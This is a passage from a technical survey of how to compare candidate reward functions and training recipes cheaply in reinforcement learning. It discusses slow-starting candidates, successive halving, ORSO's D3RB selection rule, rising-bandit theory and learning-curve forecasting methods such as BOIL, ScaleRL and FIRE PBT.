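On the same image task, weighting profiles with extra emphasis on high noise earned lower rewards than a standard profile early in training and higher rewards later. These profiles were slow starters, but they are a training choice rather than a reward function. Reward functions may well produce more reversals like this, because they can change which behaviour the agent aims for, while a weighting profile only changes how it learns.

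### Which score should decide the cut?

Successive halving compares runs by a single score at each cut. The study of weighting profiles used each run's highest recorded score, while other researchers use the score of the latest policy. These scores can rank runs differently, because an agent's performance often falls and recovers during training. Suppose reward A's agent has just reached its best score of 0.50, and reward B's agent peaked at 0.58 before slipping to 0.40. A cut based on the latest score keeps A, but a cut based on the peak keeps B.

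Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem within single training runs, using one well-established learning algorithm on standard control tasks. Researchers usually report either the last policy or the best of those tested at regular intervals. They found that either could perform considerably worse than the best policy the run had produced. They didn't test reward selection, but the choice of which policy to keep from a run also determines the score used to decide whether to keep a candidate reward.

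Taking the peak score also overstates performance when tests are noisy. Suppose an agent's true performance is flat at 0.50, and each test of it has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 20 such tests will be about 0.59 on average. For an equally good agent whose tests have a standard deviation of only 0.02, it will be about 0.54. A cut based on peaks would tend to keep the first agent's reward just because its scores are noisier. Longer runs with more tests inflate the peak further, so peaks from runs of different lengths aren't comparable either.

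A designer can reduce this error by saving the best-looking policy and testing it again on new episodes to see whether its high score was luck. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend a strategy of this kind, with separate validation tests and a limit on the compute they use. In their experiments, it came closer to the best policy more consistently than the usual choices did, and it selected policies more efficiently. More frequent testing also uses more compute, which matters most in short runs, where the tests can take up a large share of the total.

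The choice of score also made a measurable difference in reward search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found four design choices that clearly helped, one of which was to judge each candidate reward function by the policy that earned the most of that reward during training, instead of by the last policy. Using the highest task score seen during training gave no clear benefit. Selecting the policy by the candidate reward doesn't involve the task score, so luck in the task score can't inflate the result in the same way.

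Anyone with the records of that study's training runs could also answer the question that the reward searches leave open. On every benchmark except Assistax, the framework pauses each run at up to 20 evenly spaced points and records the task score. With 20 points, the robot-arm tasks are scored every 50,000 steps up to a million. Five of the published methods there train every policy from scratch, and all of these except CARD train 40 policies per search. With ten searches on each of ten tasks, those four methods produce up to 4 × 10 × 10 × 40 = 16,000 learning curves. For each round of eight candidates, the records would show which reward had the best score at 50,000 or 100,000 steps, and how much task success choosing it then would have lost by a million. The paper doesn't report that calculation, which would need no further training.

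## Can training time be shared out so that slow starters survive?

Successive halving loses slow starters because it never resumes training a candidate it has dropped. ORSO, the method Zhang and colleagues proposed, doesn't drop candidates. It divides training into small portions, and after each portion a selection rule determines which candidate trains next. A candidate that falls behind keeps its policy and can resume later, so a slow starter's survival depends on how often the rule selects it.

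An ORSO search begins with a set of candidate rewards from GPT-4, each with its own untrained policy. Each step trains one policy for a hundredth of a full run, continuing from where that policy last stopped, and then measures its task return. The round ends when one candidate has had a full run, or when all of them do too badly compared with the best policy from earlier rounds. GPT-4 then writes a new set, half of it revisions of the best reward so far and half from scratch, and training starts again with fresh policies. This discards any slow starter that was still behind when a rival completed its run.

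Zhang and colleagues tried five selection rules:

| Rule | Which candidate trains next |
|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Each in turn for five steps, then always the one with the best average score |
| ε-greedy | The one with the best average score, but a random one in 10% of steps |
| UCB | The one with the best average score plus a bonus for having had little training |
| Exp3 | A random one, with better odds for candidates that have scored well |
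| D3RB | The one with the smallest estimated regret so far |

All five use scores from throughout a candidate's training, not just the latest one. This delays a slow starter's recovery, because its early scores keep pulling its average down after it has begun to do well.

ε-greedy and Exp3 both guarantee every candidate a minimum share of the steps, but with these settings the share is small. With eight candidates, each is sure of one step in 80. Even if one set of eight had a budget of 15 full runs to itself, that would come to about 19 steps per candidate, or 19% of a full run. The slow starter in the crossing-curves example needs 45%.

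### Regret balancing

D3RB (doubling data-driven regret balancing), from *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023), worked best on average. A candidate's regret is the gap between the best possible task return and the return of its current policy, added up over all its steps. D3RB tries to keep this total equal across candidates, so those that learn badly get fewer steps because their regret builds up quickly.

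Nobody knows the best possible return, so D3RB works with an estimate. Each candidate has a regret coefficient d, which starts at the same value for all, and a potential

φ = d × √n

where n is the number of steps it has had. The potential is a running estimate of the most regret the candidate could have built up. Each step of the search then goes as follows:

1. Train the candidate with the smallest potential for one step and score it.
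2. Check whether its average score + d/√n + a noise allowance is still less than the highest average score of any candidate − a noise allowance.
3. If so, the candidate is further behind than its d permits, so double d.
4. Recalculate its potential.

Pacchiano and colleagues call the check in step 2 a misspecification test. Earlier methods of this kind eliminated a candidate that failed the test, whereas D3RB only delays that candidate's next turn. Doubling d doubles the candidate's potential. Because potential grows with √n, the other candidates need four times as many steps to reach the same level.

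The starting value of d determines what happens to a slow starter. In the crossing-curves example, if the coefficients for the fast reward and the slow starter both start at 1, the slow starter never fails the test, even without the noise allowances, which would make the test less strict. It comes closest to failing after each candidate has trained for 35 steps, when the fast reward averages 0.44 and the slow starter 0.29. The gap of 0.15 is just within the permitted 1/√35 = 0.17. The two candidates therefore share the training equally, which saves no compute but lets the slow starter survive and take the lead at step 45.

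If both coefficients start at 0.5, the slow starter fails after 12 steps, when its average is 0.12 and the fast reward's is 0.27. Its coefficient, d, rises to 1, and it gets no more training until the fast reward has had 48 steps. It then gets one more step and fails again, which raises its d to 2. Its next turn would come after the fast reward's 208th step, but the round ends at the 100th. The slow starter therefore stops at 13% of a full run, almost exactly where successive halving dropped it.

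Pacchiano and colleagues suggest 1 as a default for scores between 0 and 1. They also describe a variant, ED²RB, that re-estimates d after each step instead of doubling it. This lets the estimate fall again when a slow candidate catches up, which D3RB doesn't allow. The two methods performed about equally well in Pacchiano and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested only D3RB.

Both variants respond to how a particular run is going, not to how a candidate does on average. In one experiment, every option was a copy of the same unreliable learner, which sometimes got lucky and sometimes got stuck. D3RB ended with a total regret of 431, compared with 6,404 for a rule that always followed the best copy so far. Other researchers have used the method for reinforcement learning choices where runs vary a lot, such as the learning rate in *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2024).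 A lucky run is as good as any other for a designer who wants one good policy, but it is less useful if the next round's candidates are revisions of a reward that scored well because of luck.

### Results on six tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks: balancing a pole, keeping a ball on a table top, making a four-legged robot (Ant) run, making the humanoid run, and turning an object in two kinds of robot hand. They used sets of 4, 8 or 16 candidates and total budgets of 5, 10 or 15 full runs, with three seeds for each combination. At the largest budget, ORSO's task return was on average 56% higher than that of a baseline that trained each candidate to convergence before starting the next. With budgets of 10 or 15 full runs, ORSO also did better on average than the hand-written rewards.

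The baseline didn't shorten its tests, so it had no short-horizon bias, but it could try only about as many candidates as it had full runs. Explore-then-commit is plain truncated evaluation at 5% of a full run, yet it beat the baseline by a wide margin, which shows how much the number of candidates matters. If a full run is 100 steps, exploring 16 candidates takes 16 × 5 = 80 steps, and completing the winner's run takes another 95. A round therefore uses 1.75 full runs, so a budget of 15 full runs covers eight rounds and 128 candidates, compared with about 15 candidates for the baseline.

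At 5% of a full run, the fast reward in the crossing-curves example scores 0.24 and the slow starter 0.10, so explore-then-commit would almost always make the wrong choice. In these experiments, the benefit of trying many more candidates outweighed any such mistakes, though the results don't show how many mistakes occurred.

Some of ORSO's advantage may come from how it screens and generates reward functions rather than how it shares out training. Before training starts, ORSO runs a random policy on each new reward function and discards the function if it crashes or returns infinite values. In the runs Zhang and colleagues illustrate, the baseline had no such filter, and some of its first candidates were invalid. ORSO also writes half of each new set from scratch, which keeps the search from settling too early on variations of one mediocre reward.

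How much time ORSO saves depends on how many GPUs are available. The baseline's runs are independent, so a designer with many GPUs can do them all at once, while ORSO chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ORSO on one GPU took about as long to match the hand-written rewards as the baseline did on up to eight.

### Ninety-six candidates

A further experiment used Ant with sets of 48 and 96 candidates, a budget of 15 full runs and no new candidates along the way. The rules differed more here. D3RB reliably found a good reward, while ε-greedy, UCB and explore-then-commit didn't beat the hand-written reward on average. Exp3 and equal sharing gave each candidate too little training, since 1,500 steps divided among 96 candidates is fewer than 16 each.

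The result for explore-then-commit is the most informative about short tests. With 96 candidates, it spends 480 steps exploring and has 1,020 left to train the one it chooses, which is more than ten full runs. A poor result is therefore unlikely to come from too little training, and probably comes from choosing the wrong candidate after 5% of a full run. Zhang and colleagues say the greedier rules depended more on chance in training. Short-horizon bias could have contributed too, but separating the two effects would require early scores for the same candidates over several seeds.

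To check D3RB's choices, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on each of the 96 rewards, with five seeds. At full length, these 480 runs would take 32 times the search's training budget. The average task returns ranged from 0.00 to 10.24, with a median of about 5.2. In its five runs, D3RB's choices included the rewards ranked first, fifth and eighth, with returns of 10.24, 9.77 and 9.55. Their selection losses were 0, 0.47 and 0.69, at most 7% of the best return. These differences are partly noise, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

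The selection losses are small, but many of the candidates were good. Sixteen of the 96 rewards scored above 9, so a rule could drop the best five and lose only 0.54 by choosing the sixth. If only one candidate had been good, and it had started slowly, the same rule might have lost half the achievable return. The full-run scores can't show whether any of the top sixteen started slowly.

Zhang and colleagues found that sets of eight candidates with as large a budget as possible worked best overall. With a budget of 15, eight candidates can each train for a substantial part of a full run, which gives them more time to recover late than if 96 candidates shared the same budget.

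### Does the guarantee cover slow starters?

Zhang and colleagues prove a sharper guarantee for ORSO with D3RB than the general one. It assumes that one candidate's cumulative task return, the sum of its scores so far, is at least as high as every other candidate's whenever they have trained for the same number of steps. It also assumes that this candidate's average score never falls. Under these conditions, with high probability, D3RB never doubles this candidate's coefficient, and no other candidate ever gets more than one step ahead of it in training. Every candidate's regret then stays close to the regret the best one would have built up alone.

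A slow starter violates the first part by definition. In the crossing-curves example, its cumulative return stays behind the fast reward's until about step 89. To explain why a good rule has to explore, the ORSO paper illustrates such a pair early on, with one reward that does best at first and then levels off, and another that ends higher. Since neither leads throughout, the sharper guarantee doesn't apply.

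The paper also says the guarantee holds when the best candidate starts slowly. This can be true only if its rivals start at least as slowly. Under the assumption, a designer could stop all the candidates after the same number of steps, compare their average scores and, apart from noise, always rank the best one first. The guarantee is sharpest in cases where a short test would have found the best candidate anyway.

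The paper wrongly treats a rising average as equivalent to a falling regret coefficient. The true coefficient is √n times the gap between the best possible return and the candidate's average, so it can grow while the average improves. Between steps 25 and 50, the slow starter's average rises from 0.22 to 0.37, but its coefficient also rises, from 3.9 to 4.4. The error seems harmless because the proof that the best candidate's coefficient never doubles uses only the averages.

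For slow starters, the general bound by Pacchiano and colleagues remains. With M candidates and T steps in total, the regret is at most of the order

d̄ × M√T + d̄² × √(MT)

apart from logarithmic factors. To find d̄, take the highest value that each candidate's true coefficient reaches during the search, then pick the lowest of these. Nothing here requires the best candidate to lead from the start. A slow start only makes d̄ larger, and since the bound grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step eventually falls towards zero. In the long run, then, D3RB can't keep spending most of its steps on a reward that has levelled off too low.

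The regret bound can take many steps to become informative. In the two-candidate example, the slow starter's coefficient peaks at about 4.5, and the bound is roughly 37 × √T. Regret can't exceed T anyway, because scores lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative until T reaches about 1,400 steps. That is equivalent to 14 full runs, when a designer could train both candidates completely in two.

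The bound also measures regret against the best possible policy rather than the best candidate. If every candidate levels off short of the optimum, d̄ keeps growing with √T and the bound soon exceeds T. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the set contains at least one nearly optimal reward, an assumption a designer can't check in advance.

A better general rule is unlikely to make much difference. Pacchiano and colleagues point to earlier results showing that no method can in general replace d̄² with d̄ in such a bound. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025), which uses D3RB to choose network architectures for Atari games, calls the bound optimal for this reason. A rule that protects slow starters with less training time therefore has to assume something about the shape of the learning curves.

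### Using the slope of the curve

Hoda Heidari, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth studied one such assumption in 2016. In their version of the bandit problem, an option improves with each use and otherwise stays the same, just as a policy improves only while it trains. Metelli, Trovò and colleagues prove in *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) that if the curves are unknown and no further condition restricts them, any rule's regret grows in proportion to T on some pairs of options, because a curve that has stayed flat may still rise.

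The usual condition is diminishing returns, which means that each step improves the score by no more than the step before did:

f(n+1) − f(n) ≤ f(n) − f(n−1)

The curve can then never get steeper. A candidate that has had n steps can gain at most its latest improvement again in every remaining step, so its score at the end of a run of T steps is at most

f(n) + (T − n) × (f(n) − f(n−1))

The curves in the crossing-curves example meet this condition. After 25 steps the slow starter scores 0.39 and is gaining 0.012 per step, so it could reach 0.39 + 75 × 0.012, or about 1.3. The fast reward scores 0.55 but is gaining only 0.005 per step, so it can't end above 0.94. The slow starter therefore has the higher ceiling 20 steps before its score overtakes the fast reward's.

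Suppose a designer always trains the candidate with the highest ceiling and stops when one candidate has completed a full run. This method finds the slow starter among the eight candidates from the successive halving example. Each fast reward trains for 19 to 28 steps before its ceiling falls below 0.86, the slow starter's final score. The whole search takes about 2.6 full runs, compared with 2.5 for successive halving, which lost the slow starter.

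This works because the scores in the example are exact. If each score had a random error of 0.02, the difference between two neighbouring scores would have an error of about 0.03, and multiplying that difference by the 75 remaining steps would give an error of about 2 in the ceiling. Metelli and colleagues therefore average the slope over a window of recent scores and add an allowance for noise. A wider window reduces the noise but includes older, steeper parts of the curve, which raises the ceiling, so ruling anything out takes longer. The regret of their algorithm, R-ed-UCB, grows with T^(2/3) if the curves flatten quickly enough. *Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) adds lower bounds on the regret of any rule in this setting.

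Metelli and colleagues also built a test with two options in which the better one shows its advantage only after a fixed share of the rounds. For the first 20,000 rounds R-ed-UCB did no better than its rivals, but over the longer run it beat them all. Some rivals never recovered, and one that had won an earlier test with 15 options, where R-ed-UCB came second, didn't start to react until about round 100,000. R-ed-UCB did best again when the options were seven classifiers learning to sort film reviews, even though their learning curves didn't always show diminishing returns.

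### What no rule can guarantee

Diminishing returns help, but a rule can still fail badly if the curves look alike for long enough. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) gives an example with two options that improve at the same steady rate until halfway through a full run, when one levels off at 0.5 and the other continues to 1.0. A designer with compute for only one full run can't tell them apart until halfway. If the designer started with the option that levels off, the remaining compute brings the other only to 0.5. With compute for another half run, the designer could train the second option to the end.

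More candidates make the problem worse. Suppose 100 candidates all gain 0.01 per step, and after ten steps all but one level off at 0.1. The designer again has 100 steps in total. The best candidate looks like the others until it has trained for more than ten steps, so the designer can properly test fewer than ten candidates and has at most a one-in-ten chance of finding the best. The expected score is therefore at most 0.2, although the best candidate would have reached 1.0 with all 100 steps. In general, Blum and Ravichandran show that with k candidates and a budget of one full run, no rule can guarantee more than about 2/√k of the best final score.

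A larger budget weakens this limit but doesn't remove it. ORSO has 96 candidates and a budget of 15 full runs. Suppose all but one of the candidates level off at 0.4 after 40 steps. At most 37 candidates can then be trained past the point where the curves separate, so the chance of finding the best one is at most 37/96, or 39%, and the expected score is at most about 0.63. D3RB got within 7% of the best reward on Ant, so good candidates there must have been much easier to identify early, or much more common.

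Blum and Ravichandran also give a rule that comes close to the limit. The designer picks a candidate at random and trains it for as long as its score stays above a straight line from zero to m, the final score of the best candidate. When the score falls below the line, the designer drops that candidate for good and picks another at random. With diminishing returns, the best candidate's curve can't fall below the line, so the designer never drops it, however slowly it starts compared with its rivals. In the running example of eight candidates, m is 0.86 and the fast rewards fall below the line after 46 to 69 steps. Finding the slow starter takes about three full runs' worth of training on average, compared with 4.5 if the designer trained random candidates to the end until one reached 0.86.

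The value of m is usually unknown. Setting it too low keeps weak candidates in training for longer, and setting it too high can drop the best one. Blum and Ravichandran therefore spend half of the available steps training all the candidates equally. The scores and slopes at that point give a range for m, and the rule picks a value from it at random, which weakens the guarantee. If the length of the search is also unknown, the guarantee falls to less than 1/16,384 of the best score. The result shows how the problem grows with the number of candidates, but it is little help in predicting what a designer would see in practice.

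The random order improves the worst-case guarantee. If the scores alone determine a rule's choices, someone who knew the rule could make the best candidate the last one it explored. Such rules can guarantee only a share of about 1/k, which for 100 candidates is ten times worse than 1/√k. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) points out that this includes rules that always follow the steepest slope or the highest ceiling. They can do poorly when several options rise quickly and then flatten while the best one rises steadily but more slowly. Following the highest ceiling worked in the running example because the fast rewards flattened early in the run. If they had flattened at step 60 instead, each would have used most of a full run by then.

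Like MF-UCB, most of these rules aim for a high total score over the whole of training, whereas a designer wants a good final policy. The two goals can lead to different choices. In an 80-step run of the crossing-curves example, the fast reward has the higher total, 42 compared with 40, but it ends at 0.60 and the slow starter ends at 0.80. Blum and Ravichandran show that, with diminishing returns, the option with the highest total still ends with at least half the best final score.

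*Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) addresses the designer's goal directly. A rule spends a fixed budget and must then name the option that would score best if given the entire budget. Scores along the way don't count. The paper gives algorithms with guarantees on the chance of naming the wrong option and on the resulting loss, which corresponds to the selection loss. The match with reward search is imperfect, because a designer with a budget of 15 full runs wants the reward that is best after one full run and has no use for a candidate that needs 15 to take the lead.

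### Curves that start flat

All the rules that use slopes depend on diminishing returns from the first step, but learning curves in reinforcement learning often don't have them. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait environment, for example, the return could rise steeply only once the agent had learned to fish. The two robot-hand tasks in ORSO's experiments give task reward only when the object is close to its target position, so a policy may score almost nothing until it has learned to turn the object most of the way. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* extends the √k result to curves that come close to diminishing returns, but a curve with a long flat start and then a steep rise is far from that.

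On such a curve, a rule based on slopes can treat a slow starter worse than D3RB does. A candidate that scored zero in each of its first ten steps has a slope of zero and therefore a ceiling of zero, so a rule that picks the candidate with the highest ceiling won't train it again while any rival is doing better. D3RB would eventually return to the slow starter, because its potential stays fixed while its rivals' potentials grow. But in ORSO, a rival may complete its full run and end the round before that happens.

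## Can final performance be predicted from the first part of a run?

Ranking candidates by their latest scores ignores how those scores changed during training. If learning curves follow a known formula, a designer can instead fit the formula to the first part of each run, extend it, and rank the candidates by their forecast plateaus. Such forecasts have worked well in language-model training after about half a run. Much earlier than that, the scores contain little information about the plateau, especially for candidates that learn slowly at first.

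### Why an early curve hides its plateau

The crossing-curves example used the formula J(t) = A(1 − exp(−t/τ)). While t is much smaller than τ, this is close to

J(t) ≈ (A/τ) × t − (A/2τ²) × t²

The first term is a straight line whose slope gives only the ratio A/τ. A curve with a plateau of 1.0 and τ = 50 starts at 0.02 per step, and so does one with a plateau of 0.5 and τ = 25. The two differ only in the second term, which bends the curve. At t = 5, the first term for the curve with τ = 50 is 0.1, and the second term reduces it by just 0.005.

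The bend can stay hidden for longer than that. The slow starter (A = 1.0, τ = 50) and a curve with A = 0.5 and τ = 21.4 stay within 0.01 of each other until they meet at t = 12.5. They end the full run at 0.86 and 0.50, so only the slow starter beats the fast reward's 0.60.

Noise makes this worse. Suppose the designer records a score after every 1% of a full run, each with an independent random error of 0.02, and fits the formula to all the scores so far. The estimated plateaus then have roughly these standard errors:

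| Trained to | Fast reward (true plateau 0.6) | Slow starter (true plateau 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

At t = 12.5, where successive halving dropped the slow starter, a forecast is not much better than a guess. At t = 25, it would usually rank the slow starter first, even though the fast reward's current score is still well ahead. This makes it better than ranking by current scores. It is also better than multiplying the latest slope by the remaining steps, because the fit uses every point on the curve, but it depends on the formula being right.

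More precise scores improve the prediction, whereas they only made a designer who ranked by current scores more confident in the wrong choice. Repeating runs to get that precision takes a lot of compute. Ten runs of a candidate to t = 25 would cut the error by a factor of about three but use as much compute as 2.5 full runs, and a single full run would show the final score directly. Testing each saved policy on more episodes usually takes less compute, though it doesn't remove the fluctuations of training itself.

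### Borrowing from other candidates

When a candidate's own scores aren't enough to determine its plateau, the designer can add an assumption about which plateaus are likely, or use scores from candidates that have trained for longer. Freeze-thaw Bayesian optimisation (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) does both. It pauses runs, forecasts where each will level off, and resumes the most promising. The forecasts come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at untried points from values at similar points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The method also assumes that the training loss falls roughly exponentially towards its limit, as the distance to the plateau does in the crossing-curves example.

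Nguyen, Schulze and Osborne (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning*, argue that this assumption suits reinforcement learning badly because an agent's returns fluctuate unpredictably. Their method, BOIL, drops the exponential formula. Its Gaussian process covers both the settings and the length of training, so a short run with one setting helps predict longer runs with similar settings. At each step, BOIL picks the combination of setting and training length with the highest expected improvement per unit of predicted training time. They couldn't compare BOIL with freeze-thaw directly because the freeze-thaw code wasn't available.

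BOIL also changes what it predicts. It turns each curve into a single score by adding up the returns with weights that rise from near 0 early in training to near 1 later:

score = Σ r(u) / (1 + exp(−g(u − m)))

Here r(u) is the return at step u, m is the step at which the weight reaches one half, and g sets how sharply the weight rises. BOIL chooses m and g so that the Gaussian process fits the data well. A brief spike near the end of a run adds little to this score, which helps avoid selecting candidates that were merely lucky.

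The same sum favours a candidate that reaches a given level sooner, which is a mild form of the bias a reward designer wants to avoid. If all the weights were equal, the slow starter in the crossing-curves example would score only 5% higher than the fast reward over a full run, although its final return is 44% higher. Weighting later parts of the run more heavily widens the gap, but BOIL picks the weights that make curves easy to model, and these may not best reflect the designer's aim.

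Nguyen and colleagues tuned two kinds of agent on three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with 20 repetitions. BOIL found good settings in less time than Hyperband and the other methods. They attribute Hyperband's worse performance to early fluctuations, since it can't revisit a dropped setting until it draws a new pool. These comparisons rate the chosen settings by BOIL's own score, so they don't show how close its forecasts came to the final returns.

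BOIL also has fewer similar runs to use in reward search. A completed run with a balance weight of 0.4 helps predict one with a weight of 0.5, but reward functions written as separate programs have no such numerical distance between them. Without similar completed runs, a Gaussian process uses its average prediction for the later part of the curve.

Newer methods such as ifBO, from 2024, forecast learning curves with a neural network trained in advance on many artificial ones. The network can model more curve shapes than a single formula can, but when the start of a curve is consistent with several endings, the forecast still depends on which endings were common in the training data.

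The hardest curves to forecast are flat for a long time and then jump. Until the agent in Sorg's Fish-or-Bait environment learns to fish, its returns reveal almost nothing about how much a fish is worth. A reward function from which the agent never learns anything could produce the same early curve. Predicting that flat curves will stay flat is correct for most candidates but wrong for the slow starter. Predicting jumps instead means continuing to train many candidates that will never improve.

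### ScaleRL: forecasts from half a run

The strongest evidence for forecasting comes from training language models to solve maths problems. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes and combined the best choices into one they call ScaleRL. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and an automatic checker gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

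They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to these pass rates:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the asymptote, which corresponds to the plateau. C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula therefore separates how good a recipe eventually gets from how efficiently it gets there, and Khatri and colleagues advise choosing a recipe by A first.

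The fits usually excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours. The pass rate rises almost linearly during that period, and less stable recipes may stall or fluctuate before following the fitted curve.

The forecasts held up well on the recipes that trained stably:

| Runs | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Checked up to (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL and its variants, 8 billion parameters | 8,000 | 16,000 |
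| Longest run, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 16,000 | 45,000 |

In each case the later pass rates stayed close to the extended curve. For the longest run, the fit gave an asymptote of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The asymptotes from three repeats of ScaleRL were within 0.015 of their average, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

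These fits extrapolated to two to three times the training length covered by their data. A designer who has to train every candidate for half a run before forecasting saves at most half the compute, whereas successive halving saved two-thirds in the eight-candidate example. In that example, the slow starter was also already ahead at the halfway point, so a forecast would have added nothing. Forecasts from half a run are more useful when the curves cross after the halfway point.

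### How much depends on the formula

The longest run also shows how wrong a forecast can be with a different formula. Models in pre-training, the stage before reinforcement learning, usually follow a power law, which here would be A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Fitted to the same scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the asymptote to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 from both starting points.

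The two formulas are nearly identical at high compute, but their forecasts differ because the power law has no slow beginning, so early scores distort its estimate of final performance. Even with half the run complete and about 75 measurements, the forecast depended on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues could choose well because they had long runs to check against, but a designer with a new task and only short runs would not know which formula to trust.

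Their fitting procedure also limited the sigmoid's possible error by searching only for asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could never have returned 1.0. The estimate of 0.645 is well inside that range, so the limits don't explain it, but they encode prior knowledge that a reward designer may lack.

The sigmoid allows for a slow start, but it can't predict the plateau from a flat beginning. With B = 2, a run at a tenth of C_mid has made only about 1% of its total gain. At that point, two runs that started from zero and have asymptotes of 0.5 and 1.0 would differ by only 0.005.

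Precise measurement helped too. Each pass rate came from 16,000 answers, so the random error from testing was at most about 0.004, a fifth of the error assumed in the crossing-curves example. With errors that small and no other noise, the standard error of the slow starter's plateau, as estimated at t = 25, would fall from 0.3 to about 0.06.

### Recipes that led early and ended lower

The study found clear slow starters among its recipes:

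| Recipe | Half the gain reached after (GPU-hours) | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 0.645 |

According to the fitted curves, when the standard recipe has made half of its gain, the recipe with longer answers has made only about 6% of its own, and the one with larger batches (more answers per update) about 8%. Choosing the leader at that point would mean picking the standard recipe and losing about 0.035 in the eventual pass rate. That loss is modest but larger than the 0.02 margin for noise.

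None of these changes involves the reward, and almost nothing else in the study does either. Two changes to the baseline recipe had large effects on its asymptote. One was a different loss function (the formula that turns rewards into weight updates). The other was more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices concerned how the machines divide the work, how the updates average over answers, and which problems the model practises on.

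Only one comparison changed the reward itself. To keep answers from growing too long, ScaleRL cuts off the model's reasoning and makes it answer. The alternative was a penalty on correct answers that starts at 12,000 tokens and grows to a full point at 14,000. After 16,000 GPU-hours, the penalty had brought no improvement. The study shows that a training recipe's ceiling can be forecast, but it has just one small test of this for reward functions, and the two versions in that test had similar ceilings.

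The effect of a single choice also depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues started from ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, the asymptote stayed within the margin for noise every time, even for the loss function and numerical precision, which had mattered much more in the baseline. Forecasts for reward functions need the same caution, because the plateau reached with a given reward function also depends on the learner.

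Unstable recipes did not follow their fitted curves. One recipe based on DeepSeek's published method broke down after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers exceeded the length limit. The formula can only rise towards its asymptote, so it cannot represent a collapse.

Few reward searches would have enough compute for this procedure. A single comparison run took 16,000 GPU-hours, more than 80 times as many as a whole Eureka search, and used newer hardware. But robot simulations need far less compute, and long training curves from a few candidates might be enough to test whether a formula works on a given task.

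### Choosing by rate of improvement

A designer can also use the shape of the curve without forecasting a plateau. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) chooses between networks by how fast they are improving. The method is meant to correct a bias in population based training (PBT), in which many networks train side by side. At intervals, a network with a low score copies the weights and settings of a better one, then changes the settings slightly. PBT has the same short-horizon bias as meta-optimisation and tends to lower the learning rate far too early. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the schedules PBT found gave an average test accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

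Their version, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups. One group competes on current scores as before. Networks in the other groups compete on how well they would do later, which FIRE PBT estimates as follows:

1. Copy the network's weights to a separate worker.
2. Train the copy with the best settings from the next group down, which is closer to the end of the schedule.
3. Find the point where its curve and a rival's curve reach the same score.
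4. Compare the best scores they achieve over the same number of steps after that point.

The network whose copy improves faster gets the higher rating, even if its own current score is lower. With this change, accuracy on ImageNet rose to 76.5%. Dalibard and Jaderberg also report faster learning and higher final performance than PBT on some reinforcement learning tasks.

The method explicitly assumes that if two networks perform about equally well and train with the same or similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. In the crossing-curves example, this assumption holds only late in the run. When both candidates score 0.39, the fast reward is gaining 0.021 per step and the slow starter 0.012, so the rule would pick the fast reward. At equal scores, the slow starter improves faster only above 0.50. It reaches that score at about t = 35, ten steps before it takes the lead,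 so the rule helps a little.

Comparing two candidate rewards also violates the condition about similar settings, since each agent is learning to maximise something different. A closer adaptation would be to copy both policies, train the copies on the same reward for a while, and compare how fast their task returns rise. This would test which reward had prepared its agent better for further learning, but every candidate would need extra training.

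When one curve lies entirely above another, FIRE PBT has no shared score from which to compare them. It then assumes that curves never get steeper and checks whether the higher curve, if shifted down, would still be improving faster. A sudden jump after a flat stretch violates this assumption, which bandit rules that use the recent slope also make.

### A language model that reads the plots

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make the forecast. The system searched for training schedules for language models on four sets of questions, in chemistry, biomedicine, music theory and general science. It proposes settings such as the learning rate, trains for a while, and then either continues from a saved checkpoint with new settings or starts again. The reward functions stayed fixed, so the study tests the stopping method rather than reward selection.

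Every 15 minutes, a language model decides whether to stop the current run after looking at plots that compare it with the best run so far. Its instructions protect slow starters. It can't stop a run before step 10, may stop one only if the validation score has no realistic chance of beating the record, and must let the run continue when uncertain. It is also told that a run that is behind can still win if its curve is steeper.

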